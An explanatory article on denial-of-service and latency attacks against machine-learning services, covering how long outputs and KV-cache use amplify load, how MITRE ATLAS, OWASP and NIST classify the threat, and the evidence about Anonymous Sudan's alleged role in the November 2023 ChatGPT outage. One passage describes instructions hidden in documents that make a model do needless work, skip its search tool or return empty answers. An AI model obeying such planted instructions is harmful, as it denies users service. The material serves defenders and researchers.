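# Denial-of-service attacks on machine-learning services, including the 2023 ChatGPT outage

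## What denial of service means for an AI service

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack makes a service unavailable, or too slow to use, for its legitimate users. An attacker can do this by using up a resource the service needs, such as bandwidth, memory, processor time or places in a queue, without breaking in, stealing data or changing anything. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once, usually hijacked home routers, cameras and computers, so the victim cannot stop it by blocking one address.

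Services that run machine-learning models inherit all of this and are also vulnerable because answering a request takes a lot of computation, in an amount that varies with what the request contains. The most prominent case is the hosted language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, where millions of people share one operator's pool of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the model's arithmetic). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the harm as a loss of "timely and reliable access" for other users. Slowness therefore counts as denial of service, as when a chatbot takes several minutes to begin its answer, even if it eventually answers every request.

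### The classic attacks

The crudest method is the network flood, which uses raw traffic. One example, the SYN flood, exploits the short handshake that starts a web connection, in which the visitor's machine sends an opening packet and the server replies, then sets aside a little memory while it waits for confirmation. The attacker sends opening packets in bulk without ever confirming a connection or requesting a page. The server's table of half-open connections fills up, and real visitors cannot connect.

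An application-layer flood consists of well-formed requests that the server must process. For example, a botnet (a set of hijacked machines under one controller) might submit thousands of searches a second to an online shop, each with different words so that the database must run every search instead of reusing saved results. This takes far less traffic than a network flood, and it is harder to filter because any single search could have come from a customer.

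Algorithmic-complexity attacks need even less traffic. They exploit programs that are quick on typical input but very slow on certain rare input. The standard example is the regular expression, a pattern that software uses to search text. Suppose the pattern looks for spaces at the end of a line, and the line holds *n* spaces followed by a letter. A simple search program starts at the first space, runs through all *n*, reaches the letter and fails. It then starts again from the second space, and so on, for a total of *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps. Ten spaces take 55 steps, and 20,000 take about 200 million. Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, accidentally went down for 34 minutes in July 2016 when its servers ran a similar pattern over a post with some 20,000 consecutive whitespace characters. An attacker could have submitted the same post deliberately.

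### From the browser to the GPU

When someone submits a question on a chatbot's web page, the browser usually connects first to the network edge, a group of servers close to the user that discard malformed packets and absorb network floods. These servers often belong to a specialist company such as Cloudflare. The edge forwards the request to the application, which checks the user's login and the account's recent usage. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests or tokens one user may use in a given time, typically applies here. Many services also run the prompt through a safety filter, often a smaller model with its own computing needs.

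An attack on any of these stages can make the chatbot unavailable, even though none of them involves the main model. If users cannot log in, for example, they cannot use the chatbot even when GPUs are free.

Before the model processes the question, software splits it into tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. Language models process and generate text in tokens, and operators tend to measure and bill in them too. The request then joins a queue, where a scheduling program decides when it runs and on which GPUs.

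Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and for language models it has two stages. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an attack on hosted models, describes both. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, using computation proportional to the prompt's length. In the decode stage, it writes the answer one token at a time, with another full pass through the model for each token. A 300-token answer therefore needs about 300 passes, and the computation needed for an answer grows roughly in line with its length.

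The key-value (KV) cache makes decoding practical. It stores what the model has already computed about the conversation in GPU memory, so the server does not have to reprocess everything for each new token. The cache grows with every token read or written, so a long exchange takes up memory as well as processing time, and the server can run out of either first.

A GPU that served one user at a time would waste most of its capacity, because much of each decode step is spent fetching the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many requests. Servers therefore process requests in batches. Early systems filled a batch and waited for the slowest request to finish before starting the next batch. With continuous batching, the server admits a new request as soon as any other finishes, which greatly raises throughput. But different users' requests then share the same hardware, and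 a very long request keeps its place in the batch and its memory while new requests wait.

The tokens stream back to the browser as the model produces them. The time to first token is the wait between sending the request and seeing the answer begin, and it includes network travel, login, filtering, queueing and prefill. Queueing adds almost nothing on a lightly loaded service, but on an overloaded one it can take far longer than the other steps combined. The user sees only a blinking cursor during the wait and cannot tell whether an attack or ordinary heavy use is causing the delay.

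### What is different when the target is a model

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a September 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, gives the most careful comparison with older attacks. A latency attack is an input that makes a model do far more work than a normal input of the same size. The survey compares it with the classical network attack, which exhausts bandwidth, connection tables or server sockets, usually by sending a large volume of traffic.

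A latency attack exhausts model computation instead, whether measured in arithmetic operations, GPU time, memory bandwidth, energy or generated tokens. The most important difference, according to Gu and colleagues, is that the damage comes from the work each request triggers. A single well-formed input of ordinary size can therefore do disproportionate damage and still pass filters that count requests or measure their size. Gu and colleagues add that the weak point is the model's own input-dependent computation, which network defences do not account for.

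A language model generates text until it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit set by the operator. The prompt can therefore influence the length of the answer, which determines most of the computation required. Newer models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before they answer, and Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of them.

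The attack can be hard to notice from the output. The clearest example outside language models is an object detector, which proposes many candidate boxes around things in an image and then compares them with each other to remove duplicates. In common implementations, the computation needed for this step grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. An attacker who adds many phantom boxes can slow the detector down without changing its final list of objects, so a monitor that checks only accuracy would miss the attack. Attacks on chatbots are easier to notice, because anyone who reads the logs can see an answer that rambles or repeats itself for thousands of tokens.

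How new is all this? Against a network flood the contrast is sharp. Against an application-layer flood much of it fades, since the searches in the online shop also looked normal and also exhausted computation. Against algorithmic-complexity attacks even less remains, and Gu and colleagues accept this: they call the latency attack a version of the same idea, specialised to neural networks. Their nearest analogues are the slow regular expression and the hash collision. (A hash table files each item in a slot computed from its name; an attacker who picks names that all land in one slot turns a quick lookup into a long search.)

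Heavy computation in a language model is more bounded than in a slow regular expression, but harder to eliminate. The work behind a slow regular expression can grow with the square of the input length, or exponentially for some patterns, while decoding work grows about linearly with the number of tokens written and stops at the configured limit. However, a slow regular expression is a bug that a programmer can fix by writing a faster one. An operator cannot simply remove long answers to short questions, because they are a large part of what people want from a language model.

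An attacker can also overload a service without such clever techniques. The load on a service is the number of requests multiplied by the work per request, and an attacker can increase either. An imaginary cluster that writes 10,000 tokens a second can keep up with 20 requests a second if an ordinary answer runs to 500 tokens. If the cluster is already nearly full, 20 extra ordinary requests a second will overload it, and so will one extra request a second that draws out a 10,000-token answer. The long request has an amplification factor of 20, meaning that it causes 20 times the work of a comparable normal one. (Real GPUs have no single fixed speed, because each token takes more computation when the context is longer, but the same reasoning applies.) Attacking with ordinary requests takes more accounts or machines, but far fewer than it would take to overwhelm a server that hands out saved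 web pages, because even an ordinary request to a model takes a lot of computation. So for an AI service, the difference between a flood and a latency attack is one of degree, and a real attack can mix the two.

A high amplification factor does not by itself amount to denial of service. Gu and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring only the extra work done by the model. Whether users suffer depends on how much spare capacity the service has, whether a cap or timeout cuts the attack short, whether delays build up in a queue, and who else shares the hardware. A twentyfold increase in the work for one request may have no noticeable effect on a large cluster with spare capacity but stall a small one.

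### How the standard catalogues classify the threat

Security teams rely on shared catalogues to name and rank threats. The three best known draw the boundary of this one in different places.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a list of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes "Denial of AI Service", formerly named "Denial of ML Service". The entry covers both floods of requests and inputs that demand "heavy amounts of useless compute", because AI systems depend on specialised hardware and so form expensive bottlenecks. It does not distinguish between the two methods.

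Each technique also has a grade for the evidence behind its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) dates this scheme to September 2025. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting, and the highest, "Realized", means attackers have used it in real incidents. Denial of AI Service has the middle grade, "Demonstrated". That looks low, given that OpenAI linked the ChatGPT outage of November 2023 to traffic resembling a DDoS attack.

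A neighbouring entry, "Cost Harvesting", covers attacks that run up the victim's bill, whether or not they also take the service down. These are more commonly called denial-of-wallet attacks. In March 2026 MITRE divided the entry into excessive queries (many requests that each use little compute), resource-intensive queries (a few requests that each use a lot) and agentic resource consumption, in which planted instructions cause an AI agent, a model that can use tools, to make needless tool calls. MITRE notes that a few resource-intensive requests may be harder to detect and block than a flood. All of these have only the "Feasible" grade. Cost Harvesting differs from Denial of AI Service in the attacker's aim, which is often unknown. The traffic can be identical, and MITRE lists outright unavailability among the consequences of Cost Harvesting, so an analyst could reasonably file the same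 incident under either heading.

OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, has changed its mind more visibly. Its first list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, from 2023, included "Model Denial of Service". OWASP's *LLM04* described an attacker whose use of the model consumes exceptional resources and degrades service for everyone, and it already listed high costs as a possible result. Several of its examples involve prompts longer than the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. These examples are not very convincing for a well-built service, which can measure a prompt and reject it before using a GPU, though an application that splits long texts and feeds them in piece by piece would still process all of the text. A more telling example is an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, where an intruder exploited a weakness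 unrelated to the model by using a leaked administrator token to change the rate limits.

The next edition replaced the entry with a broader one, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". The possible results include denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model, since someone who can query without limit can collect enough answers to train a copy. The definition now centers on a missing control instead of an attack, so it would also cover a customer's script that accidentally sends too many queries.

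In the current edition, which OWASP (2026) issued in August 2026, Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the new text, the emphasis has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, meaning that attackers can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. The entry identifies reasoning models and chains of connected tools as multipliers of that cost, and OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient on its own.

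The higher rank is weak evidence that such attacks have become more common. Three-quarters of the score comes from a vote among practitioners, and the rest comes from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ranking covers every kind of risk to language-model applications, so an entry can also rise because others fall.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. One of its main categories is "availability breakdown", the loss of timely access quoted earlier. For predictive systems, such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list three routes to it. The attacker can corrupt the training data, tamper with the model's parameters, or mount an "energy-latency attack", their term for what Gu and colleagues call a latency attack. The last route requires only the ability to send queries. For generative systems, the category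 includes increased computation and instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model later reads. These instructions can give the model a time-consuming task, forbid it to use its search tool, or make it return an empty answer. The last two deny the user a search or an answer without adding work, which is why Gu and colleagues treat denial of action separately from the amplification of work.

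In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues include only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the platforms that host the models to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their taxonomy therefore covers poisoned training data that makes a model useless, even if every server is running normally, but not a botnet that locks out every user by knocking out a chatbot's login page.

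## The November 2023 ChatGPT outage and its attribution

ChatGPT failed repeatedly in the second week of November 2023. OpenAI announced partway through the outages that its traffic looked like a DDoS attack, and a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan took credit. In October 2024, US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Sudanese brothers for running that group. The prosecutors' allegation is stronger evidence of who was responsible than the group's claim, which is stronger than the traffic pattern. No court seems to have made a finding, which would carry more weight than any of these. The public evidence on how much of the downtime any attacker caused is much weaker.

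### The timeline

OpenAI held its first developer conference on Monday 6 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Cyber-Attackers Behind Persistent ChatGPT Outage* (2023), the company previewed GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, more powerful version of its latest language model, and said roughly 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also announced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers could tailor to a task.

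SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023) reports that the first technical problems began about 24 hours before OpenAI mentioned an attack, which would be Tuesday evening in California. It adds that it was not clear whether an attack caused them.

A larger failure followed on Wednesday 8 November. ChatGPT went down shortly before 9:00 a.m. Eastern time and stayed down for about 90 minutes, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. OpenAI called this a "major outage", Bloomberg reported. It also affected OpenAI's developer tools, and the company said it had fixed the problem. Google's chatbot Bard failed at around the same time, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023). This may be a coincidence, but other companies' services had also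 suffered unexplained outages over the previous two days, so it is hard to rule out a cause of this outage outside OpenAI.

Soon after noon OpenAI opened a new incident on its public status page, under the title *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023). The entries, in Pacific time, amount to this:

- 12:03, 8 November: OpenAI is investigating.
- 12:41: Engineers have put a fix in place and are watching the results.
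- 12:56: They are still watching for further problems.
- 17:23: ChatGPT and the API (the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models) are still having periodic outages.
- 19:49: The outages are due to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", and work to stop it continues.
- 13:21, 9 November: The incident is over and services are back to normal.

The incident was open for 25 hours and 18 minutes, but that figure does not measure downtime. The log records periodic outages without giving their lengths, and operators often leave an incident open for a while after the last failure to confirm that the problem is over. The engineers believed they had a fix after 38 minutes, but seven more hours passed before anyone at OpenAI publicly mentioned an attack. They may have first treated the problem as an ordinary fault, or the attackers may have stopped and come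 back, and the log is consistent with both explanations.

To users, the outage looked like ordinary overload. Some users that Wednesday got a message that ChatGPT was at capacity, as Kelly reported for CNN in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*. Others could not log in or waited longer than usual for answers. OpenAI told CNN that the incident had not compromised any user information, which is what one would expect from a denial-of-service attack.

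### Altman's explanation

On the same Wednesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason for the trouble. He posted that use of the features from the conference was "far outpacing our expectations", as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. According to TRPlane (2023), he also wrote that OpenAI had planned to open GPTs to all subscribers on the Monday but had not yet managed to, and that it expected the load to make the service unstable for a while.

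This came before the 19:49 statement, which was probably not simply a correction. The launch that OpenAI postponed was due on Monday, a day before the start of the attacks that prosecutors later alleged. Something other than those attacks was therefore already holding OpenAI back. A shortage of capacity is the obvious candidate, since companies do not usually withhold a new product from paying customers in the week they announce it. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) reported both explanations without choosing between them.

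High demand and an attack are also compatible explanations. If a service normally runs at 60% of capacity, an attacker has to add two thirds of its normal load to fill it. If a popular launch has already pushed the service to 95%, the attacker has to add only about a twentieth of its current load. (These figures are invented; OpenAI has not published the real ones.) In the second case, neither demand nor the attack would have caused the outage alone, so it makes little sense to ask which one did.

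OpenAI could see where the requests came from and what they contained, so it was far better placed than any outsider to judge whether they were an attack. However, its statement described the traffic as "reflective of" an attack, which means only that it resembled one, and OpenAI had been wrong about such a resemblance before. The Stack reports that, according to OpenAI's engineers, they mistook the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack. By November 2023 the company had a year's more experience, and it made the second judgement after hours of investigation, so that judgement deserves more trust. The statement makes it likely that hostile traffic contributed to the outages on the evening of 8 November, but it does not indicate who sent that traffic.

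The statement also concerns the incident OpenAI opened at 12:03, but retellings often apply it more widely. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, for instance, applies it to the 90-minute failure that morning. That could be right, but it is inferred from a statement about a different incident.

### The claim on Telegram

Anonymous Sudan appeared in January 2023 and used the messaging service Telegram to announce its attacks in Arabic, English and Russian. By November it was well known for disrupting Microsoft's Outlook e-mail service and Azure cloud platform in June.

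The group claimed responsibility for the ChatGPT outage on 8 November. Its stated motive was OpenAI's "general biasness towards Israel and against Palestine", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI Scrambles To Fix ChatGPT Outage*, which relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer. The group said it had used a botnet called SkyNet. According to an FBI affidavit, it also threatened persistent attacks unless OpenAI dismissed its head of research and changed the chatbot's behaviour. The affidavit does not date the threat.

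The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) made public the wording of several of the group's posts. In one, the group wrote that some ChatGPT functions had stopped working after its attack. In another, it declared the link to ChatGPT dead worldwide. In a third, it told OpenAI to learn from Microsoft's example and promised to force the company to admit that this was a DDoS attack.

The indictment gives the date of that last post but not the hour. The threat makes sense only if OpenAI had not yet acknowledged an attack, so the group had probably made its claim before the 19:49 statement. This supports the claim only slightly. The group could not then have copied the explanation from OpenAI's status page, but anyone could see that ChatGPT was down, and in June the group had made much the same accusation against Microsoft for describing its outage as a technical issue.

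There is good reason to distrust such claims, because Anonymous Sudan sold attacks and a famous victim was good advertising. On 11 November, three days after the ChatGPT posts, its channel offered access to its attack power for $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 a month. The group also sometimes posted about outages it had not caused. In March 2024 it posted a screenshot showing Facebook out of service, and the FBI later heard through a third party that the cause was an internal problem at the company. But the group had also carried out successful attacks, and employees at Microsoft and PayPal confirmed to the FBI that these had cost each company millions of dollars. Its claim is therefore more credible than an anonymous one, but does not establish that it caused the ChatGPT outage.

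Later reports add less new evidence than they seem to. *InfraShutdown*, a February 2024 alert from the security company Radware, states that the group used the SkyNet botnet against ChatGPT, but it cites the group's own Telegram posts and so repeats the group's earlier claim.

The indictment lists no attacks on ChatGPT after 8 November. It lists attacks on Cloudflare on 9 November and one on the API of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 6 January 2024. Two AI services among hundreds of targets, including airports, newspapers, hospitals and a fan-fiction archive, do not suggest that the group had a special interest in AI.

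The group's opponents disagree about what it wanted. Martin Estrada, then the US attorney in Los Angeles, told reporters that ideology was the main motive "with financial sprinkled in", as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The security firm CrowdStrike believes the brothers mostly wanted attention. Amazon, which helped to track the group, calls them digital mercenaries. The attack on ChatGPT fits all three descriptions, since it came with a political complaint, made headlines around the world and preceded a sale by three days.

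### How the attack tool worked

The group called its tool, at various times, the Godzilla botnet, the Skynet botnet and InfraShutdown. "Botnet" is misleading, because the tool did not depend on hijacked devices. Cloudflare, which calls the group LameDuck, gives the best general account in *Inside LameDuck* (2024). According to this account, an operator gave orders to a command-and-control server, which passed them to rented cloud servers. These can put out far more traffic than a home router or a camera. They sent the traffic through open proxies, which are machines that belong to unconnected third parties and forward whatever they receive.

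The proxies spread the attack over thousands of addresses and hid its origin, so victims often saw only the proxies in their records. Engineers at Amazon traced the servers to the companies that had rented them out and asked those companies to shut them down. Amazon describes the attacks as conventional and says their success against large companies surprised its engineers.

The tool mostly produced application-layer floods, though the group sometimes added network floods. According to Cloudflare, the group also got more disruption from the same amount of traffic: it looked for the parts of a service where each request takes the most processing, attacked when real users were keeping the service busy, and in some cases kept its request rate fairly low so that the traffic blended in. CrowdStrike likewise says the group quickly found the API endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests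 to a service) whose failure would bring down everything behind them.

All of these methods would suit an attack on a chatbot in its busiest week, because each request takes a lot of computation and the service has little spare capacity. But Cloudflare was describing the group's attacks in general and did not specify which methods the group used on OpenAI.

Because the group rented its tool to customers, attacks made with it are harder to attribute. The FBI found more than 100 users of the tool, including administrators and customers, who launched over 35,000 attacks with it in about a year. Proof that traffic came from the tool would therefore not show that the group itself had ordered the attack. An investigator would also need to know which account was used to order it.

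### What the prosecutors allege

Elliott Peterson, an FBI agent who specialises in denial-of-service cases, set out the evidence in a sworn *Affidavit* dated 20 March 2024. According to the *Affidavit*, the FBI bought access to the group's attack tool through a cooperating witness for $600 in bitcoin, and Peterson ran test attacks with it. After searching the group's servers, Peterson found those tests in the tool's database, which showed that its records were accurate. Peterson also used the database to match many of the attacks that the group had claimed on Telegram to orders from the administrator's account.

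This is strong evidence that the group could carry out the attacks it claimed and often did, but it is weaker evidence for the attack on OpenAI. Peterson states as a fact that Anonymous Sudan attacked OpenAI in November 2023 and caused intermittent outages, but does not give the basis for this. Peterson cites interviews with employees for Microsoft, PayPal and a video-game company, but cites no interview or log entry in the paragraph on OpenAI. "Many" of the claimed attacks matched the database, but the affidavit does not specify whether OpenAI's was among them. Peterson also cautions that the group had claimed attacks on many companies where the FBI had not yet verified any damage. The FBI may still have had evidence for the OpenAI attack, since an affidavit of this kind only has to show probable cause for an arrest, and Peterson notes that it leaves out much of what the investigation had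 found.

A grand jury then indicted two brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, and the court unsealed the indictment on 16 October 2024, when they were 22 and 27. The indictment covers OpenAI under Count One, which charges both brothers with conspiracy to damage protected computers, rather than in a separate count. Count One lists 145 "overt acts", the steps by which members of a conspiracy carry it out, and four of them concern OpenAI. In one, Ahmed Omer "or another co-conspirator" allegedly attacked OpenAI's servers through the group's own server from 7 to 8 November 2023, causing significant disruption to ChatGPT. The other three are the Telegram posts. The remaining counts charge Ahmed Omer alone with damaging the computers of Microsoft, the game company Riot Games and the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles.

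A conspiracy conviction of this kind requires proof of at least one overt act, not all 145, so a jury could find both brothers guilty without deciding who attacked ChatGPT. The attack may lack a separate count because prosecutors brought the case in Los Angeles, so the omission does not show that they doubted their evidence. The three victims with their own counts all suffered damage there, Riot Games and Microsoft at data centres in the area and Cedars-Sinai at its hospital, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, in another federal district.

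In the list of acts, prosecutors cite private messages about the attacks on CNN, *The Washington Post*, the Associated Press, Yahoo and the retailer Target, in which Ahmed Omer sent screenshots of the server's logs while it carried out each attack. For the attack on OpenAI, they cite only the public posts. They may be holding back more evidence for trial, but the published evidence for the ChatGPT attack is weaker than the evidence for the attack on Target.

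The alleged attack dates also do not quite match OpenAI's log. They start on 7 November, which fits the first reports of trouble, and would cover the failure on the morning of 8 November. They end on 8 November, while OpenAI kept its incident open until the afternoon of 9 November. The simplest explanation is that the attack stopped overnight and OpenAI waited before declaring the problem over, but the indictment's dates may also be approximate.

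Three accounts of the charges are accurate but incomplete, and they treat OpenAI differently. The Justice Department's announcement, which Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024) reproduces, puts the damage to US victims at more than $10 million and names Microsoft and Riot Games among them, but not OpenAI. CBS News, citing prosecutors, included ChatGPT in its list of targets. Journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2024), listed OpenAI among the companies that Anonymous Sudan had claimed to hit.

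Authorities in a country that the US has not named arrested the brothers in March 2024, and the FBI seized the group's servers and source code that month. Estrada would not tell reporters where the brothers were or whether the US would seek their extradition. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an extradition, plea, trial or conviction. According to Peterson, Ahmed Omer admitted in an interview to helping run both the tool and the group. This is an agent's account, which no defence lawyer has yet challenged in court, and the reported admission concerns the operation in general, not the attack on OpenAI.

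### The theory of a Russian front

In November 2023, many people believed that Anonymous Sudan was a group of Russian state hackers posing as Sudanese activists. The Stack called it a Russian threat group, and DeepLearning.AI's article described the attack on ChatGPT as "apparently tied to the Kremlin".

It was reasonable at the time to guess that Anonymous Sudan was linked to Russia. The group posted in Russian, worked with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking collective, and attacked targets in Ukraine. It also seemed to have more money than grassroots activists usually do. The Australian security firm CyberCX found that at least a third of the traffic in the attacks it studied came through paid proxies, and estimated that these alone cost at least AU$4,000 a month, according to SoS-VO's *Expensive Proxies Underpin Anonymous Sudan DDoS Attack*.

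The court papers plausibly explain the group's funding. It charged $1,700 a month for access, so two subscriptions could pay for those proxies, which cost AU$4,000 (about US$2,600 in 2023). With dozens of customers, it would not have needed government backing. Peterson rejects the theory that it had such backing because the investigation pointed to leaders based in Sudan.

Some smaller details in the indictment are more persuasive than that conclusion. In January 2023 Ahmed Omer asked another Telegram user whether they ran a channel called Anonymous Russia, then asked them to share a post about an attack on Dutch airports. That reads like a newcomer looking for publicity, not a member of a Russian unit talking to a colleague. In April 2023 he asked an accomplice to be ready to attack the Sudanese government's websites if the country's internet went down, which would be an odd request if he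 were working for the Kremlin.

CrowdStrike calls the charges strong evidence against the theory that the group was a state front. Cloudflare is more cautious, noting that charging two Sudanese men does not exclude Russian involvement, given the shared targets and the cooperation with Killnet. The firms are addressing different questions: whether Russia ran the group, and whether it was involved at all. It now looks very unlikely that Russian officers invented the group and ran it under a false Sudanese identity. It is well established that the group had Russian allies, and Peterson accepts that it sometimes appeared to act in concert with them. It is still an open question whether anyone in Russia ever paid the group or suggested targets, and no public evidence connects Russia to the attack on ChatGPT.

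### What OpenAI never published

The public record omits most of what an engineer would want to know about the outage. OpenAI's log gives no figure for the volume of traffic. Radware reports that the tool's operators had demonstrated over 200 gigabits per second of raw traffic and had a potential of 15 million web requests per second, but these figures describe the tool's capacity rather than the traffic sent to OpenAI.

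OpenAI also did not disclose which layer the attackers hit. An application-layer flood is the best guess, based on the group's usual methods. The log lists four affected services: ChatGPT, the API, and Playground and Labs, two websites for trying out models. All four may have had trouble at the same time because the flood overwhelmed something they shared, such as the login system or the GPUs, or because the group attacked several addresses at once, as it often did.

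The share of the downtime due to demand is also unknown and may be impossible to determine. OpenAI would have to know how the service would have performed that week without the hostile traffic, and how it would have performed under that traffic if the company had not just launched its most popular features in months.

No public evidence shows that the attackers used prompts crafted to increase the model's computation. The affidavit, the indictment and the security firms' reports all describe floods of traffic. A flood could still have reached the GPUs if its requests contained ordinary prompts, but in November 2023 ChatGPT answered only logged-in users and the API required a key, so the attackers would have needed many accounts. None of the published sources mentions such accounts. The flood may have got no further than the login page, and some users reported that they could not log in.

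## What a request costs to serve and who pays for it

Once a request reaches a GPU, most of the cost comes from decode, the stage that generates the answer. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with about a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 GB. To generate each token, the rack has to read all of them from memory again, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes at least 0.87 seconds. In prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, the rack handles 8,000 tokens in about one millisecond.

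Batching recovers most of the difference: with 870 users at once, a 1,000-token answer takes up only about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time per user. Even then, a token the model writes costs about twelve times as much as a token it reads. (These are ideal figures. When Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 measured runs, the rack's expected output fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.)

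When a request arrives, the operator doesn't know how long the answer will be, only the maximum length allowed. That maximum can be very high. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 65,000 output tokens for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Reserving capacity for the longest possible answer wastes most of it, but planning for the average can leave the operator short when many long answers coincide, whether by chance or by design.

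### How much memory a conversation takes

While a request is running, its KV cache stays in GPU memory. (Between a user's messages, the server can discard the cache or move it to cheaper storage.) For a model of the standard design, the size of the cache follows from a short formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the server stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information the token then contributes. The server stores a separate key and value for every KV head in every layer, where KV heads are units that work in parallel within a layer. The head size is the number of entries in each list.

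Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). With two-byte numbers, its KV cache takes up 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB, per token. A token's text is only a few bytes long, so the cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the conversation's text. For a conversation of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes up 4.8 GB.

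Wang and colleagues ran this model on a 48 GB graphics card and let the server use 90% of the memory, or 43.2 GB. The model's 8.19 billion parameters take up 16.4 GB at two bytes each, which leaves about 26.8 GB for all users' conversations. That space can hold at most five conversations of 32,768 tokens, or about 180 of 1,000 tokens. When it fills up, the server has to make new requests wait or remove running ones from memory, and an attacker can try to cause this.

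Alibaba had already made the cache four times smaller by using grouped query attention, in which several of the attention heads that process earlier text share one set of keys and values. In this model, 32 heads share 8 sets, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 also makes the cache four times smaller, as *RateQuant* (2026) calculates for a larger model in the same family, but it may reduce accuracy. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026). The other 48 use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the conversation gets.

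Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of the keys and values, at one byte per number. By Epoch AI's figures, an 8,000-token prompt takes up 280 MB, or 35 kB per token. That is less than a quarter of what Qwen3-8B needs, though Kimi K2.6 has over a hundred times as many parameters. So each token needs much less memory than it used to, but operators have used part of the saving to allow longer conversations. A million tokens would still take up 35 GB.

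### What an answer costs in money

The usual estimate of a request's cost divides the number of tokens by the hardware's processing rate and multiplies the result by the hardware's hourly price. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes this method, then criticises it. Few large operators publish the figures needed for this calculation, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for one day in February 2025. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company's models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, the day cost $87,072.

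That comes to about $0.52 per million tokens written, including the cost of reading the prompts. A 500-token answer costs $0.00026, so a dollar pays for nearly 3,900 of them. A 10,000-token answer costs up to about half a cent.

How much more the 500-token answer costs than an ordinary web page depends on whether network traffic is counted. Suppose a small server rents for $0.10 an hour and serves 1,000 saved pages a second. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Each page then costs about $0.00000003 in computing, and the answer costs roughly 9,000 times as much. If the page is 100 kB long and the operator also pays $0.05 per gigabyte for network traffic, the page costs $0.000005 and the ratio drops to about 50. The larger ratio matters more here because application-layer floods are meant to exhaust computing capacity.

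Hardware that runs models more cheaply narrows the gap. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, a comparison by a chip research firm, puts the cost of running DeepSeek's R1 model at $0.59 per million tokens on Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, and $0.082 on the GB200, with each user receiving 54 tokens a second on either. These figures count the tokens read as well as those written, so they are not comparable with the $0.52 above, but the roughly sevenfold saving is still informative. A saving of that size would bring the 9,000 down to about 1,300.

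Caching helps too, but only with the prompt. If a prompt begins with text the server has processed recently, such as the operator's standing instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, the server can reuse its stored work. DeepSeek did this for 56.3% of its input tokens that day. Providers pass on some of the saving, and *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) prices cached input at a tenth of the normal rate. The model must still generate every answer, including any reasoning tokens, which providers bill at the output rate. Caching therefore saves the operator little when an attack uses short prompts to draw long answers.

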